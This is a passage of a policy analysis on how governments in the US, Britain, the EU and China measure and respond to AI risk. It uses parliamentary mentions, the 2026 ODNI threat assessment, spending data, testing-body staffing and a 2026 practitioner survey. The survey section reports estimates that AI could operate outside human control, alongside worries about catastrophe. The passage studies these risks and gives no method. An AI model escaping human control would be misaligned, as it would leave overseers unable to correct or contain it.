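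Counts like these measure how often legislators mention AI, whatever the subject, so a speech about AI in schools counts as much as one about pathogens. Spain had the most mentions in 2024, with 314, and Ireland came second with 145, though neither country is home to a leading developer. China's rules on chatbots came from regulators, so a reader would learn little about them from parliamentary minutes.

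Counting rules is also a flawed way to measure awareness, because an order that removes rules can add to the count. Stanford HAI counted 58 federal AI regulations in 2025, including President Trump's order replacing Biden's AI policy and his order against state AI laws.

### The annual threat assessment

American law requires the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, to report each year on the main threats to national security. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2021) began with China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI had no heading, and "emerging technology" got less than a page, between climate change and cyberattacks. In the foreword, ODNI warned about disruptive technologies and gave hacking as its example.

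The 2026 assessment, published on 18 March, has three categories: the homeland, technological challenges and other threats. The technology category singles out AI and quantum computing (Wang, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*, 2026). ODNI called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century", noted its use in combat and named China as the most capable competitor, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees a structural shift, with ODNI now treating AI, quantum computing and advanced chips as the main components of national power.

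The assessment does give AI more prominence, but mostly as a tool and an asset, which is how the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence already saw it in 2021. The assessment also appeared a few weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos. The intelligence agencies mainly watch foreign threats, so they would have little reason to discuss a dangerous model built in San Francisco, even if they were worried about it.

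### Spending

Stanford HAI adds up federal spending on AI since 2013 from public records of grants, contracts and "other transaction agreements", a flexible kind of contract that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. By the end of 2020 the total was $3.28 billion, of which $1.79 billion was grants. A year later it was $5.72 billion, including $3.46 billion in grants. Contracts and agreements in 2021 therefore came to

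(5.72 − 3.46) − (3.28 − 1.79) = $0.77 billion.

They came to $0.81 billion in 2024, an increase smaller than inflation. The Defense Department accounted for 74% of that, or about $600 million, and for 73% over the whole period. If its share was similar in 2021, it spent about $560 million that year. Grants tripled over the same three years, but the health department and the National Science Foundation awarded nearly 80% of the 2024 grants.

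The series is too incomplete to show that the Pentagon lost interest in AI. Public records omit classified contracts and may not label an AI system as AI when it is bought as part of an aircraft. The series also ends before the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic.

The choice of definition matters even more. CSET's figures for the Foretell questions put the Pentagon's AI research contracts at roughly $0.9 billion to $1 billion in 2020. Stanford's figures imply about $0.55 billion that year for contracts and agreements across the whole government. Either series can show a trend, but a 2021 figure from one can't be meaningfully compared with a 2024 figure from the other.

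Even a perfectly accurate total of AI spending would mostly measure interest in AI as a tool. A department can spend heavily on AI without considering whether a model might escape its control.

### The testing bodies

The number of staff at AI testing bodies is a better sign of concern about AI as a hazard, and both the United States and Britain started with none. By mid-2026 CAISI, the American body, had about 30 staff, and since 2024 it had received about a tenth of what its British counterpart spent. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2024, but they also promote the use of AI, so the figures are not comparable.

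The American figure probably understates the government's effort, because outsiders don't know how many people work on the NSA's classified tests. Staff numbers also don't measure power, since Britain's institute is larger but still depends on companies' consent.

### What practitioners think

None of these figures measures what officials believe. The best evidence of their beliefs is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reported in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). The institute invited 350 people with experience in the field, and 111 completed the survey between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Almost half of that group had served in the Defense Department and about a fifth in the intelligence agencies.

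Most respondents filled in an online questionnaire of more than 70 questions, and 16 answered in interviews. Everyone answered questions about general risks, warfare and policy. People with the relevant expertise could also answer sections on cybersecurity, nuclear weapons, and chemical and biological weapons. The survey opened within weeks of the Mythos announcement and closed six days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

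Asked for the three greatest AI threats to the United States, 72% included misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons. Automated disinformation came second, at 51%, although ODNI had left disinformation out of its assessment that March. Another 39% included people gradually handing over decisions to AI systems. The more specific results were:

| Area | Main worries | Main hopes or remedies |
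|---|---|---|
| Military | AI speeds up decisions beyond human command (62% put it in their top three) | Cyber defence (73%) and intelligence analysis (61%) |
| Cyber (42 answered) | AI-assisted discovery of exploitable flaws (90% call the risk critical or high); 57% expect AI to favour attackers | 81% expect AI to improve every kind of defence listed |
| Intelligence | Influence campaigns that AI runs and adapts faster than anyone can counter them | Sorting more data than analysts can read |
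| Nuclear (42 answered) | Mistaken AI warnings, and people trusting them under time pressure (62% each) | Confidence-building measures between states (72%) |
| Chemical and biological | AI makes misuse easier faster than defences improve | Monitoring for new pathogens |

Almost all respondents (96%) wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a similar rule for nuclear launches. Much smaller majorities supported the two limits that led the Pentagon to exclude Anthropic. A ban on lethal autonomy without human authorisation had 56% support, and 52% wanted a limit on AI in mass surveillance.

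The Pentagon had taken a bolder position. It wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy, which Tkeshelashvili and colleagues quote, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department knew about the hazard and had decided to accept it. Only 29% of the survey's respondents favoured speed over safety, while 32% favoured safety and 38% wanted a balance.

#### Loss of control

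The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so there was little agreement. Only 26% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI would kill more than 10 million people before 2050. Most respondents therefore seem to have understood "outside human control" to include failures well short of a catastrophe.

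In the survey's foreword, retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner, write that a majority of respondents think the risk of catastrophe is at or above the level they find acceptable. This is the survey's most striking result but also its least reliable, because only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions. Of those, 45% put the risk above their limit and 16% put it in the same range, for a total of 61%. Only about 25 people, less than a quarter of the whole sample, clearly thought the danger was too high.

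#### Who was in the sample

The researchers found respondents through professional networks and asked them to suggest others. They acknowledge that this probably attracted people who already thought AI was important. Of the sample, 93% had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and all were based in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, supported the survey. Many respondents had left government, so their answers do not show what current officials would do.

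The 2026 survey also has no earlier equivalent, since Page's 2021 survey was much smaller and asked different questions. The 2026 results show that a well-placed group took AI seriously as a hazard, but not how much opinion had changed since 2021.

### Awareness without capacity

A government may understand a danger and still be unable to do much about it. In *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Egan, Michaels and Withers wrote that the federal government needed to strengthen its ability to see what new models could do, change policy quickly, and contain an accident.

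The paper found that technical expertise was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was trying to catch up. Companies shared information voluntarily, and the paper predicted that this would become less reliable as they had more to lose by being open. It recommended more money for CAISI, protection for whistleblowers, and a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case the voluntary system failed.

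Early access under Executive Order 14409 and the companies' disclosures about cryptography let officials see more by December 2026, but both were voluntary. Some respondents to the 2026 survey complained that the government had no independent way to check what AI systems could do.

To make policy faster, Egan and colleagues recommended contingency plans and a working group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council. In the survey, 59% named speed of response as one of the biggest gaps in defending against AI threats. The government issued June's export order on Anthropic quickly but without preparation, and the order was badly aimed, which shows why plans matter. The Super Intelligence Force does some of what the proposed working group would have done, but it is temporary.

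The third capacity had improved least. Egan and colleagues wanted joint exercises with companies and a standing procedure for reviewing accidents. After the Hugging Face attack, members of a House cybersecurity panel asked OpenAI for a briefing, and Republican state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. But METR, not a federal agency, published the independent investigation. Egan and colleagues' recommendation to discuss incident response with rival states saw more progress, as Washington and Beijing agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents.

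### Rungs reached by late 2026

On the ladder of awareness, from speeches up to binding acts, the highest rung each government had reached depends on how it was looking at AI:

| Government | AI as a tool | AI as an asset | AI as a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Binding acts | Binding acts | Money, after two spells of binding acts |
| Britain | Money | Binding acts | Money |
| European Union | Left to member states | Money | Binding acts |
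| China | Money | Money | Binding acts on public services; guidance on loss of control |

The American entry for AI as a tool is based on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. For AI as a hazard, the United States reached the highest level with Biden's reporting requirement and again, briefly, with the export order. By early December 2026, it had gone back to paying for voluntary tests.

China's entries for money are the least certain because much of its military spending is secret. It set up a $47.5 billion chip fund in 2024, and researchers who examined its army's procurement documents found sustained interest in detecting American ships and satellites. Entries on the same rung can also differ greatly in scale. Britain and the United States both get "money" in the hazard column, but Britain has been spending far more on its testing institute despite having a much smaller economy.
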